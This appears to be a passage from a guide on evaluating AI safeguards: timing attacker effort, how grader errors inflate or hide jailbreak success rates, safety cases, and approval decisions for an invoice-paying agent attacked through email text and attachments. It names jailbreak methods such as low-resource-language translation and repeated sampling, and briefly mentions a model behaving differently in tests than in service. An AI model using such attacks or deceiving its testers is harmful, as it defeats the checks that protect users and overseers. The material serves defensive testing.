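Time is often a better measure of an attack that takes skill. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes drawing a curve for each tester that relates the hours spent evading safeguards to the number of harmful requests completed. The developer in the paper is hypothetical, so it gives no measured hours. The paper suggests letting testers continue after an offence that would normally get their account banned, and adding the time it would take to get a new one, as measured by a separate team. If a new account takes three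 hours to get and a tester would have lost four accounts, the tester's total goes up by 12 hours.

### When the grader is wrong

For the payment agent, a program can check whether money reached the attacker's account. Judging whether a chatbot gave useful help with a forbidden request is harder, and testers usually use another model or a simple rule to do it.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) used three grading methods to measure how well eight kinds of attack worked on three small models. Translating requests into languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time when the grader only looked for words of refusal, but 2.7% of the time when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. The rates differed partly because one of the models often translated the request back into English instead of answering it,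 which gave the attacker no help but contained no refusal.

In another trial, the researchers sent Llama 2 each of 50 unaltered requests 100 times. With one attempt per request, none of the three graders had recorded a success. With 100 attempts, the refusal-word check recorded at least one success for every request, a trained classifier for 80% of them and the language model for 50%. One person's informal reading put the figure at about 42%. Repetition therefore seems to have exposed a real weakness, but its apparent size varied more than twofold depending on who or what graded the responses.

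Repeated attempts give a grader more chances to raise a false alarm. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a grader mistakes 1% of failed attempts for successes, and its errors are independent, it would record at least one false success in 39.5% of tasks after 50 failed attempts at each. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in practice in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They collected 6,642 human labels for responses that one automated grader had called harmful. On a balanced selection of these, four other graders did only slightly better than chance. In one comparison, an attack that relied on heavy repetition ranked first before correction for false alarms and last afterward. Because people labelled only responses that a grader had already flagged, the study can't measure how many real successes the graders missed.

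Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured both kinds of error on 596 responses labelled by people. A classifier built for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful responses (its recall), and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful (its precision). Three general language models used as graders had precision between 81% and 94%, but their recall ranged from 65% down to 6%, which means one would have missed 94% of successful attacks. These were small models with untuned instructions, so larger ones may do better.

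Gao suggests multiplying a reported success rate by the grader's precision. This works only if real successes are about as common in the new test as in the one that measured the precision. Gao's figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless responses. At that rate, in a test with 1,000 attempts and ten real successes, it would flag about 168 responses, of which about ten would be real successes, giving a precision of 6%.

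A grader that rarely raises false alarms may still miss many unsafe responses. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), experts checked 270 graded responses, agreed with the grader on 86.7%, and found 26 unsafe responses it had missed. The paper reports a 9.6% miss rate, calculated over all 270 responses. Its precision figure implies that roughly 195 responses were unsafe, so the grader missed about 13% of the unsafe ones. When successful attacks are rare, people should read every response the grader flags and a random sample of those it passes.

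### From "our testers failed" to "secure enough"

When a red team finds no serious weakness, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the team was to find one if it existed. Suppose the company thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model has such a weakness. Finding none lowers that chance to about 4% if the team would detect the weakness nine times in ten, but only to about 23% if it would detect it three times in ten.

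The argument from a failed attack to an approval therefore needs several premises:

1. The testers were at least as skilled as the attackers in the threat model.
2. They made at least as much effort.
3. They had at least as much access and information.
4. They tried every important route into the system and every harmful outcome.
5. The system and conditions they tested match the authorised use and its threat model.
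6. If such attackers could do unacceptable harm, the testers would therefore probably have done it in the test.
7. They did not, so the system is secure enough for this use until something relevant changes.

Testers' skill is hard to judge from a CV. Clymer and colleagues would hire people with a record of evading safeguards and drop those who do much worse than the rest. A company can also give the team a copy of the agent with a weakness the company already knows about. If the team can't find it in the time allowed, their failure to find a weakness in the real agent is only weak evidence that it has none.

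Even skilled testers may not be as good as the best attacker. Clymer and colleagues require their testers to be more competent on average than individual novices, but a public system may face thousands of people, and one of them may find an attack method and share it. To address this, they keep testing after release, with cash rewards for outsiders who report new attacks and a budget for buying jailbreaks that are for sale.

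**Effort** depends on testers' incentives as well as their hours. Employees who want the product to launch may stop looking for attacks too soon, and any tester can get bored after a week of failed attempts. In the hypothetical safety case, contractors get a flat wage plus a bonus for evading safeguards, and own no shares in the developer.

**Access** for testers should include whatever an attacker could get, such as other AI models, attacks posted online and published descriptions of the safeguards. If the testers work from older documents than those the public can read, their failure to break the system doesn't support the approval.

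Testers can check **coverage** more directly than the other premises. For the payment agent, they can check the list of routes from its sources to harmful actions for any that nobody tried, although they can't list attack methods that nobody has invented yet.

The test doesn't **match** real use if the company tests one version and installs another, or if the clerk in the trial has more time than the clerk at work. Clymer and colleagues add that the model must behave the same way in tests and in service. They argue that deliberate deception by the model is implausible in their example, but a company would have to make that argument again for a different model and use.

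The last step also relies on the grader. If the grader missed a successful attack, the testers did not fail at all.

### Writing the argument down in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks one main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the main claim is that an AI assistant doesn't raise the risk of a certain kind of large-scale harm above a set threshold. Smaller claims cover the testers' skill and pay, the choice of harmful requests, the match between tested and released safeguards, and the developer's promise to correct a dangerous release within a month.

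Like the payment company's record of its threat assumptions, this layout shows which conclusions depend on a claim that turns out to be wrong. It also helps the company check whether its reasons suit its own risk. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk passed the threshold three months after a general-purpose jailbreak appeared, so responding within a month was soon enough. A fraudulent payment takes seconds, so the payment company needs limits already in force when the attack arrives.

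Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a claim a *defeater*. *Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a template for recording each one. Each card lists the claim at risk, the event that would raise the doubt, the reviewer, the monitoring and response methods, and the remaining risk. A card for the payment agent might cover the claim that outsiders can't add an account to the approved list. Any new tool that can edit the list would raise the doubt, and the security manager would review it. The response would be to stop payments to recently added accounts, and the remaining risk would be a clerk's stolen password.

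A neat diagram can hide weak evidence for its claims. Clymer and colleagues describe their risk model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and several claims in their example rest only on expert assessment. Reviewers should spend most of their time on the claims with the least evidence.

### Four decisions

An organisation can respond to the results in four ways. It can renew the approval unchanged, or renew it with a narrower permitted use or added controls. It can suspend the approval, which stops use of the system until somebody repairs it or gathers the missing evidence. Or it can withdraw the approval, so that any later use needs a new application.

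The limits for each decision should be written down before the tests begin, because people who want to keep a system can excuse almost any result afterwards. Suppose the payment company's supplier has replaced the model. The finance director sets the limits below for the complete system when attacked by testers who know its rules. If a result falls between the two limits, the company narrows the system's use or adds controls. It judges each route by its worst result. The plan also allows the company to judge emails and attachments separately, since it can switch off either one.

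| Measure | Renew | Suspend | Email text | Attachments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments, 95% upper bound per attempt | 1% or less | Over 5% | 0.7% (0 of 400) | 5.8% (6 of 200) |
| Skilled work before the first payment | 40 hours or more | Under 8 hours | None in 60 hours | 11 hours |
| Largest loss in a day | £2,000 or less | Over £10,000 | £0 | £2,000 |
| Genuine invoices wrongly held | 3% or less | Over 10% | 2% | 4% |

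The director chose 1% because automatic payments can't exceed £500. At that rate, 100 attempts would cost the company no more than £500 on average, which it can afford. The same rate would be far too high for an agent that could delete the company's accounts.

The agent meets every limit for renewal when attacks arrive in the email text. When they arrive in attachments, it fails the limit on fraudulent payments, because six successes in 200 attempts (3%) don't rule out a true rate above 5%. The company therefore renews approval only for paying invoices written in the email itself, and a clerk enters those that arrive as attachments.

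The narrower system needs a short test of its own, since an attachment might still reach the agent through a forwarded message. The testers make 300 new attempts and none succeeds, which puts the upper bound on the attack success rate at about 1%. The approval stands until the next monthly test. The daily cap of £2,000 on automatic payments stays in place because it limits the loss from methods the testers didn't think of.

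Slightly different facts could lead to the other decisions. If the company couldn't separate attachments from email text, it would have to suspend the agent and let clerks process the invoices. If 90% of invoices came as attachments and two attempts at repair had failed, the agent would save too little work to be worth its risk, and the company should withdraw the approval. If nobody had attacked attachments, the company shouldn't renew that part of the approval just because it had no bad result. Even 50 attempts without a success leave an upper bound of 5.8% on the attack success rate, the same as for six successes in 200.

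Suspending approval can also cause harm. Switching off a bus's sign reader removes protection against the driver's mistakes, so the bus company should compare the risk from marked signs with the risk of driving without the system. The company could keep the warnings and disable automatic braking while it runs more tests.

Advai's *Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques* describes a commercial service that uses attack tests to find the conditions in which a system fails, and then sets limits on its use. Advai acknowledges that the tests do not cover every case and that strict limits have drawbacks. Because Advai sells the service and includes no results, its account supports the idea of narrowing a system's use but does not show how well the service does this.

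### Who decides, and who tests

Advai also recommends making one manager responsible for a system's operating limits. That person should have the authority to switch the system off and should answer for the losses if it fails. In the payment company, this is the finance director, who should decide after hearing evidence from the red team and the team that runs the agent. Neither team should make the decision itself, because the team that runs the agent has an interest in keeping it, and the red team may know a lot about attacks but little about what the company can afford to lose.

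The testers should be independent of the people who built the system, particularly in their pay and line of management, but they can be familiar with the system itself. An independent outside firm may find nothing if it gets only two days and no documentation. It makes sense for the developers to explain the system and its defences, and then for the testers to choose the attacks. If the testers earn a bonus for each successful attack, somebody else should grade the results.

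Independent testing costs money, so the degree of independence should depend on the possible harm. For the policy summariser, an employee from another team can run the tests and a second person can check a sample of the grades. For the payment agent, the company should use outside testers at least for the first approval and each new model, and let them report directly to the finance director.

The director may have a good reason to exceed a limit, such as to keep paying small suppliers while a clerk is ill. The record should then give the reason, the result that failed, any temporary controls and the date the exception ends.
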